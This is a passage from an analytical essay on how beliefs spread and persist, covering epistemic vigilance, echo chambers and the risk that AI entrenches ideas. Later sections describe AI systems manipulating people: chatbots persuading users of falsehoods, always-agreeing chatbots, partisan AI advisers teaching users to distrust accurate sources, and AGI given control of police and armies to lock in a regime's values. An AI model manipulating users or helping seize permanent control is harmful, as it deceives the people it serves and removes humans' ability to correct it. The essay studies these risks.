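In the antibiotics table, retelling moved the idea away from the truth. If the 30% and the 10% were swapped, the careful version would settle at 75%. The theory of attraction is consistent with both tables, and which one applies depends on what makes people change the idea.

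Sometimes the cause lies outside the mind, a possibility that Acerbi and Mesoudi note researchers often overlook. Claidière and colleagues mention fishermen, who adapt their hooks to the local fish, and the word "indigo", whose meaning remains stable where people can look at indigo-dyed cloth. In such cases people can correct their mistakes by checking the thing itself, so their ideas about it should drift towards accuracy.

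When the cause is purely psychological, ideas drift towards whatever people find easy to notice, believe and remember, such as threats. Acerbi found negative content about five times as common as positive content in online articles classed as misinformation. The usual evolutionary explanation is that overlooking a danger does more harm than a false alarm. Gods and ghosts are memorable because they resemble people in most ways but break one or two expectations, for example by being invisible. People also drift towards essentialism, the mistaken assumption that every member of a category shares a hidden inner nature. It works fairly well for telling tigers from lions, but it makes natural selection hard to grasp, because a species is a varied population with no fixed nature. A student may hear an accurate lecture on Darwin and still come away believing that giraffes grew long necks because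 they needed them.

Morin notes that the memory processes that preserve some legends can badly distort others that suit them less well. Much of science also suits them poorly. Quantum mechanics has survived for a century because students work through textbooks and sit exams, and few of them would reconstruct it from conversation.

### Epistemic vigilance

The argument that people check what they hear starts instead from a conflict of interest, which Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) describe in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Listeners want true and relevant information, whereas speakers want to produce some effect, which a falsehood may do just as well. If listeners had no protection, they would do better to ignore one another. Since people do listen, they must be able to sort good information from bad well enough to benefit from it. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the cognitive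 scientist Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, compared humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee generally ignores someone who points to help it find something, because it has little reason to trust others. On his account, humans became more open to information than other apes, and could do so safely because they check it.

People check a claim's source by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, and its content by noticing whether it conflicts with what they already believe. If it does, they have to decide whether to doubt the speaker or revise their own view. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also pay some attention to where others are going.

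Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. In the 1990s, Daniel Gilbert's team gave volunteers statements about Hopi words, such as "a Monishna is a star", then signalled whether each was true or false. Volunteers who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the volunteers could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers repeated the procedure in 2005 with statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", the tendency to remember false statements as true disappeared.

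This answers Gilbert, but it also suggests that people are less vigilant when being wrong would make little difference to them. Someone who wrongly believes that a pharmacy stays open until ten will find out that evening. Someone who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds loses little by taking them, and most of the harm from resistant bacteria falls on other people. Mercier makes a related point about conspiracy theories. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents is likely to keep quiet out of fear, whereas people who announce that the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks show no sign of expecting the CIA to come after them. Because they don't act on most of what the belief implies, being wrong does them little harm.

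Acerbi uses this research to argue that journalists and researchers have exaggerated the threat of online misinformation. In the studies he reviews, misinformation makes up between 0.15% and 5% of what circulates on social media, and people mostly engage with political falsehoods that match what they already think. In experiments, people also underuse information from others, even when copying would help. Acerbi (2026) adds in *Digital media and cultural evolution* that those who worry most about misinformation tend to think other people are gullible, but not themselves. Mercier similarly argues that nearly everyone who refuses a vaccine has heard the accurate account somewhere, so the more common mistake is to reject something true.

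That last observation is less favorable to truth than it seems, because a population that ignores good evidence is hard to correct as well as hard to deceive. Error can also be widespread even when the share of outright falsehood is low, since a misleading selection of true facts would not count as misinformation. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are discriminating listeners, but doubts that this makes deception as rare and unsuccessful as the book claims.

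Sperber and colleagues concede that vigilance, which evolved for conversation, does not prevent "mistaken ideas, undeserved reputations and empty creeds" from taking over whole populations. One reason is that people can't tell how many independent sources they have. If ten colleagues recommend antibiotics for a cold and all ten got the idea from the same person, their agreement counts as only one recommendation. Another reason is that errors build up as a claim passes from person to person. If each person passes it on correctly nine times in ten, the chance that it is still intact after seven people is 0.9⁷, or 48%, but the seventh person sounds as sure as the first.

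Sperber and colleagues also describe beliefs that people hold partly to show which group they belong to. A mysterious doctrine that only insiders profess serves this purpose much better than a plain factual claim, which outsiders might accept too. They conclude that the success of such ideas may be "negatively correlated with their epistemic value". The case for selection depends on this negative covariance between spread and truth, and the theorists of vigilance accept it for this one class of beliefs.

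### The demand for justifications

The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022) that people might want a belief, even a false one, because it brings comfort, self-respect or the approval of friends. But people can't simply decide to believe something. They need reasons that seem good enough to them, which Williams calls rationalizations. When many people want the same belief, others can earn money or status by supplying those reasons. His main example is political media.

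On this account, a partisan website mostly serves readers who already lean its way. Mercier agrees that demand largely determines what circulates, and concludes that most fake news has little effect because its readers already agree with it. If that is right, an AI system that wrote ten times as many partisan articles would not increase the number of partisans tenfold.

The constraint Williams describes still gives some reason to worry. If people can keep only beliefs they can justify, a shortage of justifications limits what they can go on believing. A columnist writing for thousands of readers leaves many of their private doubts unanswered, but a chatbot can answer each reader's doubts as they arise. In terms of the reproduction number, this would leave people's chance of adopting a belief about the same but increase how many weeks they hold it.

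Sperber and colleagues think reasoning evolved for arguing with others. They cite people's strong tendency to look for reasons that support their own side. This tendency is a handicap for a solitary thinker but useful in a debate, where each side finds its own arguments and examines the other's. Without opponents, the same habit makes people overconfident, and members of a like-minded group often end up with more extreme versions of their initial beliefs. Someone who discusses politics with a chatbot that always agrees is in much the same position.

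### Institutions that reward accuracy

Much of this case rests on institutions, because individual vigilance works poorly at the scale of a population. As examples, Sperber and colleagues list professional licences, cross-examination in court, and peer review, in which scientists assess one another's papers before publication. They add that some institutions examine claims only to protect a dogma. Institutions keep truth competitive when accuracy helps a claim spread, and three arrangements show how people can bring that about.

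Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result recurs. A failed replication should lead fewer people to cite, teach or build on the finding, but only if they hear of the failure and their careers don't depend on ignoring it.

Forecasting with stakes penalizes people for false predictions. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If a forecaster thinks an election win is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims 95% to sound impressive, it rises to 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27. Exaggerating therefore worsens her expected score, even though it may win her an audience. The method works only for questions with a clear answer and a date, and many influential beliefs have neither.

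With machine-checked proof, a program rather than an audience decides whether an argument is valid, so eloquence makes no difference. A mathematician or an AI system writes the argument in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and the method cannot settle questions about vaccines or immigration.

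Similar checks can work among AI systems. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had four small language models solve mathematics and science problems and learn from one another's answers. An answer entered their shared memory only if every model except its author judged it correct. The models then ranked the approved answers for qualities such as clarity and trained on the best. Average accuracy reached 54.8%. Without the correctness check it was 37.8%, lower than the models' average of about 41.5% before training. The models in that version still ranked answers for clarity, so they learned from answers that communicated well whether or not they were correct. Zhuang chose problems with definite answers, which are the easiest kind to check.

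### When the institution selects for the wrong thing

Science has more of these checks than almost any other institution, but selection can still work against accuracy inside it. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath argue this in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016). They first looked at statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Methodologists had complained about low power in the behavioural sciences since the 1960s. Smaldino and McElreath found that average power to detect small effects was only about 24% and had not improved in about fifty years.

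They then built a model in which laboratories compete. One in ten of the hypotheses that the labs test is true. Each lab has a power, W, and a level of effort, e, which lowers its false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Careful work takes longer, so careful labs finish fewer studies. Journals publish positive results. Old labs close, and the labs with the best publication records start new ones. The new labs inherit their founders' methods with small random changes.

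Under the formula, careless labs get more positive results to publish, but a larger share of them are wrong. A lab with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5%. If it tests 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, it detects 80 of the true ones and wrongly confirms 45 false ones, so 36% of its 125 positive results are wrong. If its effort falls to 1 and its power stays the same, the false-positive rate rises to 67%. The lab then has 680 positive results, 88% of which are wrong.

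Over the generations, effort in the model collapsed and false findings multiplied, even though no scientist cheated or meant to be careless. Smaldino and McElreath then let labs replicate one another's work and set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at a hundred times the reward for a new publication. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Careless labs did badly on average, but the few that escaped replication had the best records of all and founded the next generation.

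The result depends on how the model rewards labs, and real committees can read papers as well as count them. Still, it shows that experts, journals and replications are not enough to keep truth competitive unless the rewards go to accuracy itself. Publication is only a proxy for accuracy, and an engagement score on a social media platform is a much worse one.

### What the view predicts for AI

If attraction matters more than selection, a large number of AI-written falsehoods should have less lasting effect than a change in who does the retelling. In the antibiotics table, one burst of either version fades within about ten retellings. But if a chatbot did half of the retelling, kept the careful version 95% of the time and turned the simple version back into the careful one 60% of the time, the careful version's share would settle at 67% instead of 25%. A chatbot that favoured the simple version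 to the same degree would lower that share to 14%, a smaller change because human retelling already favours the simple version. The view also implies that AI-made falsehoods will mostly reach people who already agree with them, and will do best on subjects where being wrong does the believer little harm.

Whether AI systems can get past human vigilance is a harder question, because that vigilance evolved for dealing with human speakers. Mercier thinks it will largely hold. He says attention limits persuasion, because people already ignore most of what others write. An extra thousand articles, or a brilliant book by an AI, would change little if hardly anyone read them. Newspapers and scientists can use the same tools as propagandists, and they start with much larger audiences. Above all, people judge a report by who vouches for it. Photographers could fake pictures long before AI, and readers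 still believe a photograph in a newspaper they trust, because the newspaper would suffer if the photograph were fake. *Under the Influence* (2026) also offers some support. It cites research in which people weighed an adviser's motives much as an ideal reasoner would, though it also cites a gap in their vigilance that speakers can exploit.

Mercier admitted that he knew little about language models, and he spoke before many people used them as everyday advisers. The limit on attention matters less when people go to a chatbot with a question. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, report that conversations with chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España says that AI systems persuade by producing dense information, whether or not it is true, and are not superhuman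 in any psychological sense. Such density would exploit people's openness to argument, which is a strength of human vigilance, by supplying more claims than a listener can check.

Kubsch (2026), a researcher in science education, makes the best case against Mercier in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*. Kubsch accepts that people are hard to deceive in ordinary conversation, but argues that this is because a confident human speaker risks a reputation and has interests that listeners can weigh. Developers train language models to give answers that people like, and people like fluent, confident ones. A model therefore sounds like a trustworthy expert whether or not it is right, and it has no personal reputation to lose over any one answer. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis, in which the training that makes a system useful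 also gets it past people's defences.

Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a ball bounces lower each time and is told that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work during each ascent and so dissipates some of the ball's energy. This is wrong, because gravity returns that energy on the way down and the ball loses energy when it deforms against the floor. A student who knows some physics may sense that something is wrong but accept the answer because of its terminology. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent language and citations, both of which can hide errors, swayed people who evaluated several models' answers. Over time, these evaluators came to tolerate speculation as "good enough".

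Labelling AI text may not help much. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found that what readers were told about the source had no apparent effect on their vulnerability to false health claims. Readers also identified accurate AI text as AI-written more often than they did pseudoscience (69.7% versus 48.5%). A reader who distrusted any text that seemed AI-written would therefore have rejected more of the accurate text than of the pseudoscience.

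Kubsch concedes that nobody has yet measured how readily people act on their doubts when an AI system is confidently wrong. Although a single AI answer may have no author to blame, the product that gives it can still earn a reputation. Sperber and colleagues observed in 2010 that people came to rely on Google because they could see that it worked. Users can judge a chatbot in the same way when its code fails to run or its recipe fails to set, but not when its answer concerns a distant war or the cause of a cold that would have cleared up anyway.

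If people came to feel that anything they read might be a trick, and had no source left that they trusted, Mercier expects they would stop changing their minds. Where he is right, AI would persuade few people of anything new, but the false beliefs they already held would also go uncorrected. Some people may instead come to trust AI. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes how people who think human experts are biased can transfer their trust to AI systems that seem neutral.

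## The case that ideas which resist persuasion could become permanent

On some subjects, people already refuse to change their minds in the way Mercier fears. A man might believe that antibiotics cure colds and that doctors deny this to save money on prescriptions. He can then explain away any doctor's disagreement. His belief is persuasion-resistant, meaning that holding it makes him harder to argue out of it. According to the third position, AI could strengthen such beliefs until one became permanently dominant.

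### How believers explain away the evidence

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, a philosophical study of pseudoscience written partly with Johan Braeckman, distinguishes immunizing strategies from epistemic defence mechanisms. An immunizing strategy is an argument that believers bring in from outside to rescue a belief, while a defence mechanism is part of the belief itself. Vague predictions are an immunizing strategy for astrologers, since nothing in astrology requires vagueness. Freud's theory of the mind contains a defence mechanism, because it holds that people repress certain wishes and resist hearing about them, which lets a psychoanalyst treat a critic's objections as a symptom. Boudry notes that the two are often hard to tell apart, because an excuse that believers repeat for long enough becomes part of the doctrine. People who learn the doctrine later also learn the excuse.

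Some believers reinterpret a prediction after it fails. When Christ did not return in 1873–74, as the movement now known as Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted, its members said that he had come as an invisible spirit. Others decide only after a test whether it counted. One water diviner left the failures out of his score, saying that his powers could not have been working on those occasions. Beliefs about magic can be circular, with people reasoning that the spell was genuine because the evil spirits left, and that the spirits must have left because the spell was genuine. Conspiracy theorists take missing evidence as a sign that the conspirators hid it, and contrary evidence as a sign that they forged it.

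Some doctrines also treat doubt as a fault in the doubter. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, told his followers that everyone who had ever attacked the organisation had crimes to hide. Some Marxists dismissed their critics as prisoners of bourgeois class consciousness. A member who begins to doubt can then take this as evidence that something is wrong with her. Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive*, add that religious authorities once treated the idea of testing a doctrine as blasphemy and backed this with force. They think such protection has weakened in secular democracies, where nobody can stop researchers from testing whether prayer heals the sick.

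The same defences recur in these very different belief systems, but the examples don't show how much the defences help a belief survive, because researchers are less likely to study beliefs that had them and died out anyway. For example, Immanuel Velikovsky's theory that cosmic catastrophes explain the stories in the Bible won a large following in the 1950s. Its supporters protected it from criticism in much the same ways, but most people today have never heard of him.

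### Bubbles and echo chambers

Most of these defences work on evidence, but others make believers distrust the people who present it. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two situations that people who write about social media often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other views, perhaps only because their friends resemble them. In an echo chamber, they may hear other views constantly, but they have learned to distrust everyone who holds them. Exposure to the missing facts can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may have no effect or even strengthen the belief.

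Nguyen illustrates this with an imaginary cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control every human outside the group. The leader also warns that outsiders will deny this and call the group a cult, so outsiders confirm the warning when they do. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this technique evidential preemption. A short calculation with invented figures shows how it works.

Suppose a follower thinks the story about the ghosts is as likely to be true as false. She expects outsiders to deny it 90% of the time if it is false, but only 30% of the time if it is true. When an outsider denies it, her confidence should fall from 50% to 25%:

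(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

Now suppose the leader has persuaded her that, if the story is true, the ghosts will make outsiders deny it 95% of the time. The same denial now raises her confidence in the story to 51%. She reasons correctly in both cases, and the leader has changed only what she expects to hear. She also has a new reason to trust the leader, who predicted the denial.

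Edgar Welch, who belonged to an online forum that promoted the Pizzagate story, went into the restaurant with an assault rifle to look for the children supposedly held captive there. He found none and surrendered to the police. Other members of the forum concluded that he was a paid actor and that the conspiracy was even more powerful than they had thought.

Some researchers dismiss worries about both bubbles and echo chambers because American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and spend similar amounts of time there. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how many people live in echo chambers, since distrust is harder to measure than browsing. Nguyen relies mainly on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on the broadcaster Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and similar programmes, which describes how Limbaugh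 discredited other news sources to his audience.

Echo chambers are also hard to leave. Nguyen compares them with the usual account of how cults recruit, in which new members lose touch with outsiders and come to depend on the group. (Some scholars of religion reject that account as a slur on minority faiths.) A woman who has learned to distrust everybody outside would lose both her friends and her sources of information if she left. This keeps people in the group, but it may not keep them convinced. Members who have privately stopped believing can all leave at once if leaving becomes easier, so a belief is less secure when people only profess it.

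### What AI could add

Evidential preemption depends on predicting what outsiders will say, and an AI adviser could do this far better than a cult leader. If it knew what a user was about to read and whom she was about to meet, it could warn her of each objection and supply an answer. Each accurate warning would give her another reason to trust it.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected ideological groups to use AI on their own members as well as on potential converts. The tools included software that tests messages on an audience, news feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Developers could also train such systems on a measure of how far each user's ideology had shifted. A community's chat logs would become valuable for working out what kept its members loyal. Kokotajlo thought the likely customers were people who wanted to become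 more faithful to their existing beliefs, not people who wanted to make themselves believe something absurd.

Kokotajlo doubted that these tools would improve suddenly or massively, and saw only about a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. One reason for concern was that propagandists had always learned slowly and from poor data, whereas AI systems could learn from millions of conversations at once.

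The essay opens with a more drastic worry from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai imagines software that produces the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. Anyone who joined a discussion would then risk having somebody else's software change their values. One reader saw only two long-term defences: building AI systems that can tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, or talking only to trusted people and AI systems and blocking everyone else. The second defence would block honest correction as well as manipulation, so a group that adopted it would preserve its existing mistakes.

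Kokotajlo was somewhat more hopeful and mentioned formal debate between AI systems as a possible remedy. If every side has an equally good advocate, the side with the truth might win more often. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely in general, given how public discussion had gone in the internet's first decades, though people might achieve it in some fields by setting the rules of debate. Whether this addresses Dai's worry depends on whether the software can persuade people of true conclusions more easily than false ones. It probably can where listeners can check the arguments themselves, but may not be able to where they can't.

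People might also ask AI to strengthen their convictions to impress their friends. In an online debate about this, one participant argued that many people gain status by showing loyalty to a cause, and that if a few of them used AI to make their loyalty unshakeable, others would do the same to keep up. Another participant replied that the opinions that bring status keep changing, so anyone who fixed her values today would soon be out of fashion.

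Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, combined several of these worries in a short speculative story set in 2028, in which each political camp has its own AI adviser. Tests suggest that the most accurate adviser is one that few people like, because it is slow, expensive and off-putting to talk to. At first its supporters make money by betting against the others. The gap then narrows, and many short-term decisions improve. But the partisan advisers also get better at keeping their users, partly by teaching them to distrust the accurate one. Because committed users are harder to convert than undecided ones, the advisers race to win over the undecided. By the end, nearly everyone belongs to a camp they will never leave.

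Gooen's story is fiction, and it assumes that persuasion works well on undecided people and hardly at all on committed ones. But it is right that undecided people are the resource that matters. They run out in the story, though in a real population more are born every year.

### Why resistance is not enough

A simple model shows how much resistance to persuasion can achieve. Suppose that each year a share a of outsiders adopt a belief and a share b of its holders drop it. The belief's share of the population, x, stops changing when gains equal losses:

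a(1 − x) = bx, so x = a / (a + b)

Suppose that each year a fraction a of outsiders adopt a belief and a fraction b of its holders abandon it. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.001, the long-run share of people who hold the belief is 0.01 / 0.011, or 91%. If b were also 0.01, it would be 50%. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so making holders ten times less likely to leave raises it as much as making outsiders ten times more likely to join. If b is zero, the share eventually reaches 100% however small a is, because people keep joining and nobody leaves. With a at 0.01, that would take about 69 years to reach half the population and 230 years to reach 90%.

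The model leaves out death, which makes permanence look easier than it is. If one holder in a thousand drops a belief each year, the average holder in the model keeps it for a thousand years, far longer than anyone lives. The model also assumes that outsiders convert at the same rate whether or not they ever meet a holder.

A better model lets conversion depend on contact. Let β be the number of converts a holder would make in a year if everybody else were open to the belief. Each year a share d of the population dies, and the same number of open-minded newcomers arrive. Gains are now βx(1 − x) and losses are (b + d)x. If the belief survives, the two balance at:

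x = 1 − (b + d) / β

With β = 0.05, a holder makes at most one convert every twenty years, and with d = 0.02, people stay in the population for fifty years on average. If no holder ever changes her mind, b is zero and the long-run share is 60%. If β is only 0.015, a holder makes at most 0.75 converts in fifty years, and the belief dies out even though no holder was ever persuaded to give it up.

Resistance still helps a great deal. With β at 0.05, the belief's long-run share of the population would be 60% if no holders dropped it and 20% if a fiftieth of them did each year. But resistance can only bring b down to zero, and holders would still die. It may also make the belief harder to spread. Boudry and colleagues point out that most people are suspicious of a claim that no evidence could count against, such as Carl Sagan's example of an invisible dragon that lives in a garage and leaves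 no traces. Members who distrust outsiders also talk to fewer of them. If closing the group to outsiders cut b from 0.02 to zero but also cut β from 0.05 to 0.02, the belief's long-run share would fall from 20% to zero.

Small improvements in persuasion matter most to beliefs that spread slightly too slowly to survive. Kokotajlo thought that even a tool that made an idea spread 10% faster would be important. For a belief with β at 0.05 and no defections, such a tool would raise the long-run share of the population holding it from 60% to about 64%. A belief with β at 0.019 would die out without the tool, but with it would survive among about 4% of the population.

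So far every newcomer has arrived uncommitted. In practice, parents pass on many of their beliefs. If a share k of the children who grow up with holders become holders themselves, only the rest count as losses, and the formula becomes:

x = 1 − (b + d(1 − k)) / β

The table shows the long-run share when no adult ever drops the belief.

| Children of holders who keep the belief | Long-run share if β = 0.015 | Long-run share if β = 0.05 |
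|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 87% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A belief that spreads poorly among adults could die out or become dominant, depending on whether children are raised in it. If a government successfully taught the belief to 95% of all children and no adult ever dropped it, at least 95% of the population would eventually hold it, even if no adults converted.

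### Closing the remaining exits

Every community today loses some of the children raised in it or some of its adult members. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that later technology could let a community keep them all. He assumes that people may well develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can) within the lifetimes of people now alive, and that very rapid technical progress would follow.

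Newcomers would be less of a problem because most of them would probably be AI systems, whose designers could choose their values. Parents might eventually be able to choose some of their children's values too. MacAskill contrasts this with the dictatorship in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where many people secretly hate the regime. A ruler whose subjects were created to approve of the regime would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, designers could build the moral opinions of their own time into the next generation. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as old scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral opinion improves in the same way, choosing the values of the young would remove one of the main ways of correcting it.

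Beliefs could also stop losing holders to death. An AI system does not age, and its owners can restore it from a copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality in the 1950s and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. In the model, d would be zero, and a belief that never lost holders would eventually reach everyone even if it gained converts very slowly.

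That leaves people who change their minds. MacAskill expects that digital people, whose beliefs would exist as code or numerical weights, could edit those beliefs directly. A religious zealot might choose absolute certainty. Someone who is 99% sure can still be persuaded, because evidence can raise the 1% chance she gives to being wrong. If she makes herself 100% sure, no evidence can change her mind, so b is zero by choice. Less drastic choices could have the same result. A person who decides to obey a particular teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, has no reason to reverse either decision.

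In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how an institution could preserve its aims without relying on any of its human members. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power first writes down the rules it wants to keep, then trains an AGI to enforce them and gives it control of the police and the army. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. It periodically restarts an original copy to check whether the versions in use have drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this check to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

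Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of society locked in when its long-run future was once in real doubt and has since become much less uncertain. This definition covers rulers who could change their minds but never will, and a society that keeps changing but can no longer reach most of the futures once open to it.

Even a well-protected regime faces accidents. If it had one chance in a thousand of collapsing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. It could last forever only if the risk kept shrinking. If the chance of collapse were 10% in the first century and halved each century after that, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never ending. MacAskill gives reasons why the risk might shrink. Rulers would get better at preventing rebellion and foreseeing natural disasters, and a civilisation that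 had discovered nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology. He answers the objection that nothing in history has lasted by arguing that history could still settle into a permanent state, as a roulette ball settles after moving unpredictably.

This case depends on many assumptions. One is that whoever built such a system could give an AGI exactly the goals they intended, which nobody can yet do reliably.

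Stored copies also create a weakness, because, as Kokotajlo points out, anyone who stole a copy of an AI system could experiment on it until they found an input that changed its mind, which nobody can do with a person. MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will happen. He estimates that this century will remove roughly a third of today's uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be.

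*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an earlier version of the argument, objects that lock-in would require one power to take over and impose its values everywhere, and that MacAskill had described only one way this might happen, a sudden leap in one AI's abilities. It adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. The Forethought essay partly answers the first point. Countries that could defend themselves might each lock in their own values, or bind one another by treaties that AGI systems enforced. But in that case no single belief would dominate.

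### Rivals and schisms

Committed believers also get in one another's way. The physicist Mauro Mobilia, and separately the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, studied models in which some people never change their minds while everyone else keeps responding to the people they meet. In a simple version, each flexible person repeatedly copies the opinion of someone chosen at random from the whole population. If a share p of the population is committed to opinion A and a share q to its rival B, the average share holding A settles where:

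x = p + (1 − p − q)x, so x = p / (p + q)

If 2% of people are committed to A and 1% to B, A's average share is two thirds, however many people held it at the start. Uncommitted people keep switching, and the population never reaches agreement while both committed groups remain. If the 1% disappeared, everyone would end up with A. A small, stubborn minority can therefore stop a much larger group from winning completely, which gives anyone who wants to make an idea permanent a strong reason to suppress that minority.

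These committed people never die, which makes the stand-off more stable than it would be in a real population. Suppose two closed beliefs compete in the earlier model with turnover, where β is 0.05 for one and 0.045 for the other, and no adult abandons either belief. The stronger belief leaves 40% of people uncommitted, but the weaker one can replace the holders it loses to death only if at least 44% are uncommitted. The weaker belief therefore shrinks by about 0.2% a year and halves roughly every 350 years. If all the children in both groups kept their parents' belief, neither group would shrink, and the division could last indefinitely.

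Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies. One reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo accepted the point. Permanent division would prevent any one belief from taking over, but people who were wrong would still be impossible to correct.

Closed groups also suffer from their mistakes. The Xhosa believers lost their cattle, and the users of a bad adviser in Gooen's story lose their bets. Such losses constrain beliefs about harvests and investments more than beliefs about the afterlife or distant history, where a mistake may do a group no harm for centuries.

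The defences create another weakness. Boudry and colleagues argue that a doctrine no evidence can refute is easy to alter, because no evidence can settle which version is right. Freud's followers split into rival schools, and a secret committee had to keep his theory pure. Some people who believe the American government staged the 9/11 attacks now accuse others of trying to discredit the movement by spreading the claim that no plane hit the Pentagon. Leaders can hold such groups together only by using their authority and expelling dissenters.

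AI could remove much of this weakness. Kokotajlo expected ideologies that used persuasion tools to split less often, because the tools would give every member the same version. An AI adviser that answered all questions about a doctrine would prevent the kind of drift that divided Freud's followers, if its owners regularly checked it against a stored original. But this works only if one group controls the adviser. If dissenters can copy and retrain it, breaking away becomes easier, because the new sect has its own AI to promote its version constantly.

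### Resistance that protects the truth

Resistance to persuasion is sometimes justified. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise, who would have done well to believe that most people around him were untrustworthy and out to undermine his true beliefs. Distrust is also unavoidable, because people can't check everything themselves and have to decide whom to believe. Even a climatologist relies on statisticians, chemists and programmers for some of the evidence for climate change. People often decide by rejecting whole groups. *Epistemic health, epistemic immunity and epistemic inoculation* uses the term "epistemic immunity" for robust resistance to such things as questioning certain ideas or believing certain sources, whether those sources are quacks or doctors.

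Philosophers disagree about whether this makes some echo chambers good. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem for people who want knowledge, and that anyone in one should try to escape. The disagreement is partly about what we should expect of a believer. The German dissident's distrust kept his beliefs true, but if he had been wrong, it would have kept him from correcting them, and he could not have told the difference from inside.

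Nguyen thinks echo chambers are faulty because their members distrust outsiders for being outsiders, whatever their record. Someone who distrusts a newspaper for repeatedly printing false stories can change her mind if it improves, but improvement won't change the mind of someone who distrusts it for belonging to the other side. This suggests that people could protect true beliefs without making them permanent by basing trust on a record that outsiders can improve. Choosing absolute certainty, an option MacAskill describes, would rule this out and would be safe only for someone with no mistakes to lock in. Kokotajlo would bet that everyone who used persuasion tools to strengthen their own convictions would strengthen some wrong ones.

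## Does tuning AI for audience response make its claims less true?

Kokotajlo expected ideological groups to test messages on an audience and keep the ones that worked. Companies and political campaigns can use AI to do the same. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the messages that get the best response tend to be more or less accurate than the rest.

### Picking the best of several drafts

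Suppose an AI system writes 20 drafts of a message, and a company publishes the one that does best with a test audience. Give each draft a score for response and a score for accuracy, both in standard deviations from the average draft. If the two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, then:

expected accuracy of the chosen draft = r × expected response of the chosen draft

Suppose an AI writes 20 drafts and the one that gets the strongest audience response is published. The effect on accuracy depends on r, the correlation between accuracy and response across drafts. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected change in accuracy is 1.87r standard deviations. If 80% of the claims in an average draft were accurate, with a standard deviation of 10 points across drafts, an r of 0.3 would raise the published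 draft's average accuracy by 0.56 standard deviations, to about 86%. An r of −0.3 would lower it by the same amount, to about 74%.

| Number of drafts | Response of the best draft | Shift in accuracy if r = 0.3 | Shift in accuracy if r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 12 | 1.63 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.97 | −0.97 |

This shift is the selection term of the Price equation in a simple case, where one draft leaves a copy and the others leave none. Each extra draft adds less than the one before, and going from 20 drafts to 1,000 less than doubles the shift. But a developer who trains the model on the winning drafts changes the average draft, and can then select again from the new ones.

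The calculation assumes that the correlation, r, is the same among the best drafts as among ordinary ones, which may be wrong. Clear, well-supported drafts may do better than muddled ones, which would make r positive over most of the range. But the only way to beat the best honest draft may be to make something up.

### Political persuasion and the number of claims

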